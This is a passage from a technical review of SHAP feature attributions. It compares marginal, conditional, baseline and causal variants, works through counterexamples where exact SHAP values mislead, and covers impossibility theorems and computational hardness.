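The second row matters to anyone who reads the sign of an attribution as the direction in which a feature moves the output. One of their examples is the model 100x + y with three equally common rows: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y from 0 to 1 while x stays at 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, yet y's conditional attribution falls from about +16 to about −8. The only row with y = 0 also has x = 1, so learning that y is 0 reveals that x is 1, and y gets part of the credit for x. Marginal SHAP gives y −0.67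 and then +0.33, which matches the linear formula.

The third row is less worrying. Suppose a model adds two independent features that can each be 1 or 2. The first is 2 for 90% of people and the second is 2 for 10%. For someone with 2 for both, marginal and conditional SHAP both attribute 0.1 to the first feature and 0.9 to the second. Janzing and colleagues reply that this is correct, because the unusual value contributes more to the gap between the prediction and the average.

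Conditional SHAP satisfies linearity, the counterpart for models of Shapley's additivity axiom, as long as the list of features stays fixed, because conditional expectations are linear. Sundararajan and Najmi report that it breaks linearity, but their example does not support this because it changes the list. It explains a model y² using only the feature y, and a model x using only the feature x, but explains their sum using both. For the rare input (5, 5), y gets 22.5 from the first model and 0 from the second, but 13.25 from the sum. If both features are on the list throughout, y gets 11.25 from the first model and 2 from the second, which add up to 13.25. The example shows that changing the list changes the attributions, as duplicating the cough column did.

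Another of their examples concerns the consistency property in Lundberg and Lee's theorem. It compares the models √x + y and x + y, where the features are independent and x is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The second model is more sensitive to x everywhere, but the attribution of x at x = 2 falls from 0.032 in the first model to 0 in the second. This happens because 2 is the average of x, while √2 is slightly above the average of √x. The theorem still holds, since x's marginal contributions in the game also fell. But a developer would be wrong to take "consistency" to mean that greater reliance on a feature cannot shrink its attribution, even when the features are independent.

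To see whether such problems arise in practice, Sundararajan and Najmi fitted a linear model to records of 442 diabetes patients, using three of the ten available features. Conditional SHAP gave nonzero attributions to the seven unused features, while baseline SHAP gave them zero.

The way they estimated conditional SHAP added another problem. They averaged the outputs of patients who shared exact values, but with continuous measurements hardly any patients do. Any one feature then identifies the patient, so whichever feature is added first gets the whole difference between that patient's output and the average. Each feature comes first equally often, so they all end up with equal shares. They found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to cause this. Treating nearby values as matches helped, but the attributions then depended on how close the values had to be. Better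 estimates can fix this problem but can't remove the credit for unused features, which appeared in the copied-feature example even with exact probabilities.

Their own preference is for baseline SHAP. They prove that, apart from technical conditions, it is the only method with a list of properties that includes linearity, symmetry, zero for unused features and indifference to units such as Celsius or Fahrenheit. This is a stronger result than the 2017 theorem because it concerns the model itself. It still takes the reference input as given, though, and the reference can change every attribution. (Their appendix also has a counterexample to the claim that symmetry is redundant, which predates van Batenburg's thesis by several years.)

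### The causal argument for marginal SHAP

Janzing and colleagues reach a different conclusion by asking what causes the model's output. They distinguish a person's actual income from the number in the model's income field. A person's income may affect their debt, or their job may affect both, but changing the income field affects only the model's output, not the debt field.

To measure a field's effect, marginal SHAP sets it to the value of interest and draws the absent fields from their usual distribution. Conditional SHAP instead draws the absent fields from the values that usually accompany the known one, such as a high income, which mixes the effect of income with the effects of those other fields. On this view, the 2017 paper's approximation was right even though its definition was wrong. Janzing and colleagues wrote partly to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating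 conditional expectations more accurately.

In their version, the absent fields all come from the same row, which preserves the relationships among them. Drawing each field from a separate row breaks those relationships and can change the average output. For example, if a model multiplies two identical features, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, its average output is 1/2 when the values come from the same row and 1/4 when they come from different rows.

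They also ran experiments on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone sensor measurements. Across 1,000 runs of each setup, marginal SHAP came closer than conditional SHAP to what they defined as the correct attribution, a feature's weight times its difference from its mean. That is also the formula for marginal SHAP on a linear model, so the experiments confirm that the two versions differ on correlated data but don't show which one is better.

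### The argument for respecting dependence

The work they most wanted to discourage was *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* by Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019). It starts from the idea that a coalition's value should be as close to the full prediction as the known features allow. Under squared error, the conditional expectation is the best such guess, so ignoring what a known feature such as income reveals about a missing one such as debt cannot improve it.

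Their software estimates how the absent features depend on the present ones. When three or fewer features are present, the best-performing version gives more weight to training rows that resemble the input. When more are present, it assumes that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution. On simulated data with ten skewed features, its average error was 0.199, compared with 1.182 for Kernel SHAP. The experiment treated the exact conditional SHAP value as the correct attribution, so it favours the conditional definition by design, the reverse of the flaw in Janzing's experiment. It does show that the new estimator works and that Kernel SHAP is a poor way to estimate conditional SHAP.

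Aas and colleagues explained a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of real customers' account activity. For one customer, their method identified a group of features as the biggest reason for a higher predicted risk, while Kernel SHAP identified the same group as the biggest reason for a lower one. Nobody knows which explanation is right for that customer, but a bank officer would draw opposite conclusions from them. The methods largely agreed on two features that were almost independent of the rest and disagreed on two that were not.

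Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, came closer to a neutral test. They generated data with 20 features that are normally either all near 0 or all near 1. In 1% of rows, the first five features took the opposite value from the other 15. A model trained to detect these outliers was right every time. A good explanation should give its five largest attributions to the first five features. Between a quarter and two-thirds of marginal explanations did not, depending on how noisy the data were. Conditional SHAP made far fewer errors.

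The marginal calculation failed because it created its own outliers. Combining some values from a normal row near 0 with others from a row near 1 produces the kind of mismatch the model had learned to flag. This is strong evidence against marginal SHAP for models that detect unusual combinations, but it is less informative about models that add up mostly separate effects, where such combinations matter less.

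Frye and colleagues also examined what conditional SHAP measures by training a model to predict whether a person had taken LSD from their use of ten other drugs. They then trained 1,024 more models, one for each subset of the ten features. Averaged over the data, the first model's conditional SHAP values matched the gains in accuracy from giving each feature to the retrained models. So for a good enough model, conditional SHAP shows which features in the data predict the outcome, regardless of how the model works internally.

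Whether that is a strength depends on the question. Frye and colleagues further trained a neural network that predicted high incomes from census records, penalizing it for responding to changes in sex. The new model agreed with the old one on more than 98.5% of the data. Sex's overall marginal SHAP value dropped to zero, while conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both models. Janzing and colleagues could fairly say that the zero is correct, since the new model barely uses the sex field. But an auditor would be mistaken to conclude from the zero that the model now treats men and women differently from before, and someone could deliberately exploit that mistake.

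### Letting the purpose decide

Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right version depends on the purpose of the explanation. Marginal SHAP, which is "true to the model", suits people who want to know how a particular model works, while conditional SHAP, which is "true to the data", suits those who want to learn about the world that produced the data.

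Their example of the first purpose is a model that predicts loan defaults. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution and changed up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster than following the conditional ranking. This result was almost certain because the model was close to linear, and in a linear model a feature's marginal attribution is the change in output from moving that feature to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the others. It shows which features to edit to change the model's output, but not everything an applicant needs to know to improve their finances.

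For the second purpose, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a sparse model, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP found more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal SHAP, because conditional SHAP gave some credit to genes that the model did not use. This makes conditional SHAP more useful to a biologist choosing genes for further tests.

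However, marginal SHAP also found more of the genes when Chen and colleagues replaced the sparse model with one that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Fitting that model took seconds, whereas calculating conditional SHAP values took six hours on a laptop. Changing the model can therefore be a faster way to learn about the data than changing the explanation.

The experiment also casts doubt on choosing between marginal and conditional SHAP by the type of model or data alone. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) suggests marginal SHAP for sparse models and conditional SHAP for highly correlated inputs. The gene study had a sparse model and correlated inputs, so this advice supports either method, while the purpose of the study makes the choice clear.

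A third experiment shows that credit for unused features can be informative. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index (BMI). When they included BMI among the features to explain, conditional SHAP gave it some of the credit and gave the other features less. If the omitted feature were race, an auditor could treat such a result as a sign that other features might be proxies for it. The researchers add that a simple check of correlations could also reveal this.

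### Adding causes in the world

Conditional SHAP uses correlations between features regardless of what causes them. In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) instead use the model's expected output if someone could set the present features in the real world, including any effects this would have on the other features. Unlike Janzing and colleagues, they do not separate the real features from the model's input fields.

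One of their examples is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. Suppose that each degree adds 2 rentals, that winter days are on average 8 degrees colder than the yearly average, and that today is a winter day only 3 degrees colder than that average. The model therefore predicts 6 rentals below average. Marginal SHAP gives −6 to temperature and 0 to season, as it would for an equally cold day in autumn. Causal Shapley values give −8 to season, because winter makes days cold, and +2 to temperature, because today is mild for winter.

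Conditional SHAP gives the same numbers here, but it would also give them if the causes ran the other way. Consider a model that predicts hotel bookings from the season and ignores temperature. Conditional SHAP credits temperature because it reveals the season. Causal Shapley values give temperature no credit because changing it does not change the season. They still average over all feature orders with equal weight, so they keep the symmetry that asymmetric Shapley values give up. But the user has to know which features cause which others, and a wrong assumption about that leads to a wrong explanation.

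### The cost of each choice

When features are dependent, every version of SHAP has a weakness. Conditional SHAP can give credit to features that the model never uses. Marginal SHAP has to run the model on inputs that may be impossible, where training did not constrain its behaviour. Baseline SHAP has the same problem as marginal SHAP, and its attributions also depend on a single reference input.

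The first problem is more serious when the question is whether a model uses a particular feature. A nonzero conditional SHAP value is not evidence that the model uses the feature, however much data or computing time is available. This also affects tests built on attributions. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes an audit that trains a second model to guess people's protected attributes, such as sex, from the Shapley values of the first model's decisions. If the second model succeeds, this is supposed to prove unequal treatment. But with conditional SHAP, it could succeed by using the attributions of features that the first model ignores.

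The second problem is more serious for flexible models and tightly linked features, as in the outlier test. Users can at least check for it by looking at whether the feature combinations that the calculation feeds to the model make sense. Marginal SHAP with this check is therefore the better starting point for most questions about how a model works. Conditional SHAP is better for questions about what can be learned from the data, but it requires estimating how the features depend on one another, and that estimate can be wrong. The choice matters little when the two versions agree, as they did for the nearly independent mortgage features.

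Sarpong and Commey give similar advice for tabular data. They recommend reporting marginal SHAP by default and discussing conditional SHAP when features are structurally linked, such as when one column is calculated from another. In their survey of 105 works, they trace many disagreements between explanation methods to five choices, including the value function and the reference input. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices alongside results. They consider it a problem that attributions change with the baseline only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their attributions as the only correct ones.

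## Exact SHAP values that mislead: constructed models and impossibility theorems

Even when features are independent, so that conditional and marginal SHAP give the same values, the exact SHAP value of the one feature that determines a prediction can be zero. Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and Olivier Létoffé have published models with this property since 2023 and want to replace SHAP's value function. An impossibility theorem from 2022 shows that, for flexible models, the SHAP values at one input may be no better than random guessing for telling whether raising a feature would raise the output. Both results are compatible with the uniqueness theorem, which does not cover what people infer from the values.

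### Sufficient sets and relevant features

The critics define a feature's relevance using logic instead of averages. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their values in the explained input guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any one feature from it breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

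In "1 OR 1", either value guarantees the result, so each value is a minimal sufficient set by itself and both are relevant. A sickness score of 2 requires both fever and cough, so the only minimal sufficient set contains both symptoms, and both are relevant.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* that a feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values can be changed to alter the prediction. Changing an irrelevant feature is therefore never necessary to get a different prediction.

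A model may rely heavily on a feature for other inputs even if that feature is irrelevant for the input being explained, and the counterexamples depend on this.

### A zero for the decisive feature

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, x₁ and x₂, that each equal 0 or 1. A regression tree outputs 1 whenever x₁ = 1. If x₁ = 0, it outputs 3/2 when x₂ = 1 and −1/2 when x₂ = 0. All four inputs are equally likely, and the prediction to explain is the output of 1 at (1, 1).

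| Features present | Inputs that match | Average output |
|---|---|---|
| None | All four | 3/4 |
| x₁ | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1 |
| x₂ | (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 5/4 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 1 |

If x₁ comes first, it raises the expected output from 3/4 to 1, a contribution of 1/4. If it comes second, it lowers the expected output from 5/4 to 1, a contribution of −1/4. Its SHAP value is the average of the two, 0. The other feature, x₂, contributes 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 1/4.

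Yet x₁ = 1 guarantees an output of 1 whatever the value of x₂, and the only minimal sufficient set is {x₁}. SHAP therefore assigns all of the attribution to the irrelevant feature, x₂, and none to the relevant one, x₁.

These attributions violate no axiom. The base value of 3/4 and the two attributions add up to 1, as local accuracy requires. The null player axiom does not apply to either feature, because each changes the expected output in at least one order. The contributions of x₁ cancel completely, whereas fever's contributions of +5 and −3 to the sickness score cancelled only partly.

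Baseline SHAP has the same problem. In *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) use a model that outputs 1 if x₁ = 1, and 2x₂ otherwise. They explain the input (1, 1) against the reference input (0, 0). Again x₁ alone guarantees the output, but its SHAP value is 0, while that of x₂ is 1.

### Honours students and arts students

The attribution for one person can also depend on how the model treats people unlike them. In *Explainability Is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2024) imagine a small college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The features are whether the student is an honours student, whether they come from an urban home, and their field (humanities, arts or sciences).

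They compare two decision trees that both predict 1 activity for every honours student and 0 for every non-honours student outside the arts. The trees differ only on non-honours arts students. The first predicts 7 activities for those from urban homes and 4 for the rest, while the second predicts 3 and 2. The prediction to explain is for an urban honours student in the sciences.

| | First tree | Second tree |
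|---|---|---|
| Base value | 1.42 | 0.92 |
| Honours student | 0 | 0.28 |
| Urban home | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Studies sciences | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Prediction | 1 | 1 |

Honours status is the only relevant feature in both trees, which treat every honours student identically. Ranked by SHAP values, it comes last in the first tree and first in the second.

Arithmetic explains this reversal, though Marques-Silva and Huang call the reason for it "inscrutable". In the first tree, students without honours average 1.83 activities, so learning only that a student has honours lowers the expected number. For a student already known to study science, the same information raises it from 0.5 to 1, because science students without honours do no activities. These two effects happen to cancel. In the second tree, students without honours average 0.83 activities, and learning that a student has honours never lowers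 the expected number.

They say such results arise because the calculation averages over every coalition, including those that leave out the decisive feature, and uses the numerical size of outputs that the student did not get.

### How far the counterexamples reach

*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* lists several ways in which exact Shapley values can disagree with relevance. To see how common they are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant yes/no functions of four yes/no features. In more than 99% of the functions, an irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value. In more than 55%, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one, and in 1.9% an irrelevant feature ranks highest. The extreme case of the first student tree, where every relevant feature gets zero and every irrelevant feature gets a nonzero value, never occurs.

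These percentages count functions, each of which has 16 inputs to explain, so the share of explanations affected may be much lower. The functions are also a poor sample of trained models, because most are close to random tables of zeros and ones, whereas people train models on data that have some pattern. Still, the result establishes that it is normal for exact SHAP values to disagree with relevance, and that this does not require an elaborate construction.

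Later work ruled out some possible objections. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of yes/no features, there are functions whose Shapley values rank irrelevant features above relevant ones. Huang and Marques-Silva found similar disagreements between Shapley values and feature relevance in models with more than two classes and in publicly available decision trees.

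A remaining objection was that all these models jump between a few output values, unlike a typical neural network. Létoffé and colleagues answer it with a continuous model of two features, each spread evenly between 0 and 2. They define it in four pieces, but at the setting they choose it simplifies to

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 + (x₁ − 1) × s

where s is always positive. If x₂ is at most 1, s is 1 when x₁ is below 1 and 2 when it is above. If x₂ is greater than 1, s is 7x₂ − 6 when x₁ is below 1 and 3 − x₂ when it is above. The output therefore rises with x₁ everywhere, and x₂ only controls how steeply.

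At the input (1, 1), the output is 1 and stays 1 for any value of x₂. The average outputs for the four coalitions are the same as in the regression tree, so x₁ again gets 0 and x₂ gets 1/4. (The averages printed in the paper, 1/2, 1, 3/2 and 1, belong to a different setting of the model, but x₁ gets 0 under both.) The model is Lipschitz continuous, meaning there is a limit to how fast its output can change, so this kind of smoothness does not prevent the problem.

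### Relevance and average contribution

A defender of SHAP can reply that relevance and average contribution are different quantities and need not agree. In the continuous model, for example, the output falls as low as −7 when x₂ is high and x₁ is low, and such inputs lower the average to 3/4. Learning that x₂ = 1 rules them out and raises the expected output to 5/4. So x₂ helps explain the gap between this prediction and the average, even though it plays no part in guaranteeing the prediction.

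Huang and Marques-Silva anticipate this reply and accept that someone might see no great problem in two measures that cannot be compared. They argue that any sensible measure of importance should still give an irrelevant feature zero, because the feature matters neither for keeping the prediction nor for changing it. They and their colleagues also point out that Štrumbelj and Kononenko, in describing their method, said a value of 0 indicates that a feature makes no contribution.

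This criticism is well founded. A student who reads that honours status contributed 0 will probably conclude that it made no difference, which is false. Users therefore need to know that a SHAP value of zero can result from large contributions that cancel out.

In both papers, Létoffé and colleagues call a SHAP score misleading when it disagrees with the feature's relevance. The counterexamples prove that SHAP scores can be misleading in this sense, but they do not show how often readers draw a wrong conclusion from them.

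Relevance also has weaknesses as a measure of importance. A sufficient set must guarantee the prediction for every combination of the other features, including combinations that never occur. If an applicant's income and debts guaranteed a loan in every case except that of a 19-year-old with 40 years of work experience, those two features would not be sufficient. Marginal SHAP also runs the model on impossible inputs, but it averages over them, whereas a single impossible input can make a set insufficient.

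Some users defend SHAP by pointing to its record. Létoffé and colleagues quote 2025 work by Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik, which acknowledges that studies have found limitations but cites SHAP's effectiveness, its role in discoveries in leading journals and more than 34,000 citations of the 2017 paper. Létoffé's group replies that popularity cannot establish rigour, and calls for a reassessment of the most significant conclusions that rest on SHAP. Although citations do not answer a counterexample, a constructed tree is not evidence against a particular medical or engineering finding, especially one that researchers have confirmed by other means.

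### A value function based on sufficiency

The critics object to the value function, not to the Shapley value itself. Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but use a new value function, which is 1 if a coalition is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. In the regression tree, x₁ turns an insufficient coalition into a sufficient one whether it is added first or second, so it gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. Honours status gets 1 in both student trees.

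These corrected scores are zero for irrelevant features and only for them. The proof has two parts:

1. Suppose adding a feature makes an insufficient coalition sufficient. The enlarged coalition contains a minimal sufficient set. That set must include the new feature, because otherwise the original coalition would already have been sufficient. The feature is therefore relevant, which means that an irrelevant feature never contributes anything.
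2. Suppose a feature is relevant. Take a minimal sufficient set that contains it and remove it. The remaining coalition is insufficient, and putting the feature back makes it sufficient, so the feature contributes 1 in at least one case. Since no feature can contribute a negative amount, its average is positive.

In 1954 Shapley and Martin Shubik measured a voter's power by how often the voter turns a losing coalition into a winning one. The corrected scores are based on the same idea, with features in place of voters.

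Changing the value function loses much of what people use SHAP for. The corrected scores add up to 1, not to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. They are also never negative, so they do not show whether a feature pushes the output up or down.

They can also ignore the size of an effect. In the linear model from the dispute over additivity, income contributes 10 points and age contributes 2. Guaranteeing the exact score requires fixing both features, so each gets 1/2. The same even split made Kumar and colleagues' alternative rule useless for linear models.

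Users can soften this by treating outputs within some tolerance as equal, but then the scores depend on the tolerance. An error in the 2025 paper by Létoffé and colleagues illustrates this. The paper explains the same regression tree with a tolerance of 0.5, so an output of 3/2 counts as equal to 1. Fixing x₂ = 1 is then also sufficient, so both features are relevant and each has a corrected score of 1/2, but the paper lists only x₁ as relevant. The 2026 paper requires exact equality, which corrects the example.

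Létoffé and colleagues also tried a milder change that is easier to compute. They replaced the model with one that outputs 1 if a prediction matches the one being explained and 0 otherwise, and ran the ordinary SHAP software on it. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs in total, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified version never did. But the trees came from the group's own earlier counterexamples, and the authors acknowledge that the modified version offers no general guarantee.

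### Comparing nuSHAP with SHAP

*The Explanation Game* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) introduced nuSHAP, a program that estimates the corrected scores for larger models. It samples random orders of the features and records how often each feature completes a sufficient coalition. Checking sufficiency against every possible input would take too long, so nuSHAP checks it against a sample of rows. A coalition passes if every sampled row that matches the explained input on the coalition's features also has the same prediction.

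They compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on 50 inputs from each of ten tabular data sets and on 20 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Both programs used the same rows, which SHAP had generated. The models ranged from logistic regression to a neural network.

To measure agreement, they compare the top feature in each ranking, then the top two, and so on down to the top five. At each depth they compute the share of features the two lists have in common, giving each depth half the weight of the one before. They conclude there is "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of scores.

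Their own results do not support such a sweeping conclusion. The table gives the mean overlap when SHAP values are ranked with their signs and when they are ranked by absolute value. The last column gives 2 divided by the number of features, which is an upper limit on the average overlap between two random rankings.

| Data set | Features | With signs | By absolute size | Random, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
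| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| corral | 6 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| adult | 14 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| connect_4 | 42 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| clean1 | 166 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| dna | 180 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.01 |
| MNIST | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.003 |

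Agreement is high on iris and moderate on the two other small tables. It is higher than random rankings would produce on every data set except MNIST, where there is no agreement. The overlap is still low on most of the larger tables, where the two methods usually highlight different features. "Essentially no correlation" is a fair description of the result for MNIST and close to fair for coil2000, but not for the rest.

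With these weights, identical lists score only 0.97 when the comparison stops at the fifth feature, and only 0.94 for iris, which has four features. Marques-Silva and colleagues also find it surprising that the overlap is never exactly 1, but their highest scores for mux6 and iris are 0.97 and 0.94, so for some inputs the two methods agreed completely on the features compared.

The comparison treats nuSHAP as correct, so it cannot show which method is at fault when nuSHAP and SHAP disagree. The paper describes nuSHAP as "guaranteed" not to mislead, but that guarantee covers only the sampled rows. The paper acknowledges this when it calls nuSHAP's explanations accurate to the data but not to the model. For MNIST, the sample averaged 2,930 rows, a tiny fraction of the possible images. Ties may also lower the overlap. If fewer than five features are relevant, nuSHAP gives all the others exactly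 zero, so their order in its top five is arbitrary. For the larger data sets, SHAP's values were estimates, so some of the disagreement may come from estimation error rather than the value function.

### An impossibility theorem

The counterexamples concern what guarantees a prediction, but many users want to know something more modest, such as whether a slightly higher income would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) examines two such questions. The first, about recourse, is whether raising a feature a little would raise or lower the output. The second, about spurious features, is whether the output responds at all to something that should not matter, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

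They treat the user's inference as a statistical test. The user applies a rule to the attributions for one input to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near that input, such as "if the attribution is positive, the output rises with the feature". The rule's score for rising models is its chance of being right on the rising model where it does worst, and its score for falling models is defined the same way. Any rule that ignores the attributions gets two scores that add up to 100%. For example, tossing a coin scores 50% on both, and always answering "rises" scores 100% for rising models and 0% for falling ones.

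The theorem shows that no rule based on the attributions can do better than this total, if the attribution method has two properties:

- Complete: the attributions are locally accurate, with the average output over the background data as the base value.
- Linear: if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the entire model.

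Marginal SHAP has both properties. So does integrated gradients, a popular method for neural networks that adds up the model's slopes along a straight path from a reference input to the input being explained.

The theorem also assumes that some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the model comes from a class flexible enough to let it behave one way near the input and another way further away. Ordinary neural networks meet the second assumption because their output can change slope in many places.

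### Why the proof works

A model with one feature shows the idea. Suppose the explained input is x = 0, the user is interested in values between −1 and 1, and the background data contain only 0 and 3, equally often. Compare two models:

- Model A outputs x between −1 and 1, then falls in a straight line to −2 at x = 3.
- Model B outputs −x between −1 and 1, then falls in a straight line to −2 at x = 3.

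Models A and B both output 0 at the input and average −1 over the background, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of +1 in both. But a small increase in x raises the output of Model A and lowers that of Model B. Any rule that uses only the attribution to predict the direction of this change must give the same answer for both models, so any gain in accuracy on one comes with an equal loss on the other.

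Both models can take any value at x = 3. If they return to 0 there, the feature's attribution is 0 for both, even though the output responds to the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that any model behaviour near the input can occur with any attribution. They extend this to many features by building the model as a sum of one-feature functions, which they can adjust separately because Shapley values are linear.

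The student trees work the same way. Changing the model's outputs for people unlike the student changed the attributions, even though the model treated honours students the same as before. Attributions that account for the difference between a prediction and an average must depend on everything that goes into the average.

### From the worst case to trained models

A worst-case theorem does not show whether models with misleading attributions arise in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues first address this with a simple family of models, ax² − x, where a is drawn from the standard normal distribution. If the background has a mean of zero and a mean square between 1/2 and 1, the attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the model's slope there for at least 28% of draws.

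They then trained neural networks on eight standard data sets, five of tables (including credit approvals and the origin of wines) and three of images. For each data set they trained ten networks with different random starting points and explained 20 test examples. To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the output at 20 points. The rule for recourse predicted a rise in the output if the attribution exceeded a threshold, while the rule for spurious features used the attribution's absolute size. They tried 40 thresholds for each rule.

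SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the input, including LIME and the plain gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to random.

Part of SHAP's failure in the recourse test comes from the rule of reading an attribution's sign as the direction of a feature's effect. Even in a linear model where more income always helps, an applicant with below-average income gets a negative attribution for income, so the rule is wrong for everyone below the average. Dividing the attribution by the applicant's income minus the average would recover the coefficient exactly. The theorem rules out even this reading for flexible models, but the experiments did not test it. The experiments are therefore good evidence against the usual way of reading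 SHAP values, which Bilodeau and colleagues took from published applications, but weaker evidence that the values contain no information about direction.

The SHAP values in the experiments were also estimates. For the tables, each came from 100 background rows and 500 sampled coalitions.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to decide exactly what they want to know and then test it directly by running the model on relevant inputs. For example, to find out whether a slightly higher income raises an applicant's score, a user can compute the model's output at a few nearby incomes. Anyone who can compute SHAP values can also compute these outputs.

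They prove how well this works for detecting whether a model responds to a feature. The guarantee needs a limit L on how fast the output can change. Suppose the user wants to detect a response of at least ε when the feature moves by up to δ. With n random trials, the user never raises a false alarm and detects a real response with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, a 1% response and a 5% change in one feature, five trials give a probability of 92%. The number of trials needed rises steeply when several features may matter only in combination. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, a probability above 90% requires roughly 20,000 trials.

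A single SHAP explanation that combines 100 background rows with 500 coalitions can take 50,000 model outputs. In the experiments, querying the model directly gave the right answers with only 20 outputs per feature. For a narrow question about one feature, querying the model directly takes less computation and is more reliable than computing and interpreting SHAP values.

### Questions outside the theorem

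SHAP by construction divides the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the features, and the theorem does not affect this. It also does not apply to linear models, or to models from a class too restricted to bend in the way the theorem requires. For instance, if a lender forces its model's score to rise with income, the direction of income's effect is known before anyone computes an attribution.

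Bilodeau and colleagues proved the result only for marginal SHAP. They expect a similar result to hold for conditional SHAP, but it would need a different proof.

The theorem also requires features that take a range of values, so it does not cover yes/no features. This excludes one of the paper's main examples, a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' hazard ratio. A trial either applies a criterion or drops it, so there is no small neighbourhood of values to consider. The regression tree with two yes/no features is the better argument against the study's inference, because the tree's decisive feature has a SHAP value of exactly zero.

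The theorem also assumes that the user sees attributions for only one input. A second explanation at x = 0.5 would distinguish Model A from Model B, because the attribution rises from 1 to 1.5 in Model A and falls to 0.5 in Model B. More generally, local accuracy means that explaining several nearby inputs reveals how the output changes between them, but this works only because it amounts to querying the model directly.

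### Ranking correlated features

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a 2026 paper, proves a theorem about ranking features across several models. When features are collinear, meaning that they carry nearly the same linear information, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking here is one that orders every pair of features, which is unrelated to completeness as Bilodeau and colleagues define it.

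The proof takes four lines and relies on the Rashomon property, under which equally good models can differ in which of two features matters more. Suppose two such models are given a person's height in both centimetres and inches, and one relies more on the centimetres while the other relies more on the inches. A faithful ranking puts centimetres first for the first model and inches first for the second. A stable ranking is the same for both, so it must be unfaithful to one of them or leave the two features unordered. The argument applies to any attribution method, and the proof assistant Lean has checked it.

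Each ranking may describe its own model correctly, so this result, unlike the student trees, does not suggest that the explanation of a single model is wrong. But training the model again could reverse the order, so it would be a mistake to treat either ranking as a fact about which feature matters in the world.

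## Estimating SHAP values: computational hardness and error

The counterexamples and the impossibility theorem concern exact SHAP values, but most values people see are estimates. A model with n features has 2ⁿ coalitions, so with 30 features and 100 background rows, evaluating every coalition requires computing more than 100 billion model outputs.

A linear model has as many coalitions as any other model with the same features, but its SHAP values come from a one-line formula. So having many coalitions doesn't by itself make the calculation hard. Since 2020, computer scientists have worked out which other models' SHAP values can also be computed efficiently.

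### Models with a shortcut and models without

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that, if the features are independent, computing SHAP values is about as hard as computing the model's average output. One half of the proof follows from local accuracy, because subtracting all the attributions from the prediction leaves the average output. A fast method for SHAP values is therefore also a fast method for the average.

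The other half is cleverer. The Shapley formula gives the same weight to all coalitions of the same size, so it needs only the total worth of each size. Suppose every feature is 0 or 1, the explained input is all 1s, and a feature equals 1 with probability p. Pick a positive number z and change each p to (p + z)/(1 + z). The new average output, multiplied by (1 + z)ⁿ, equals

V₀ + V₁z + V₂z² + … + Vₙzⁿ

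where Vₖ is the total worth of the coalitions with k features. Computing the average for n + 1 values of z gives enough equations to solve for all the totals. For "1 OR 1", the expression is 3/4 + 2z + z², because the empty coalition is worth 3/4, each value alone is worth 1 and the pair is worth 1. Repeating the procedure with one feature fixed at 1 and then at 0 gives that feature's SHAP value.

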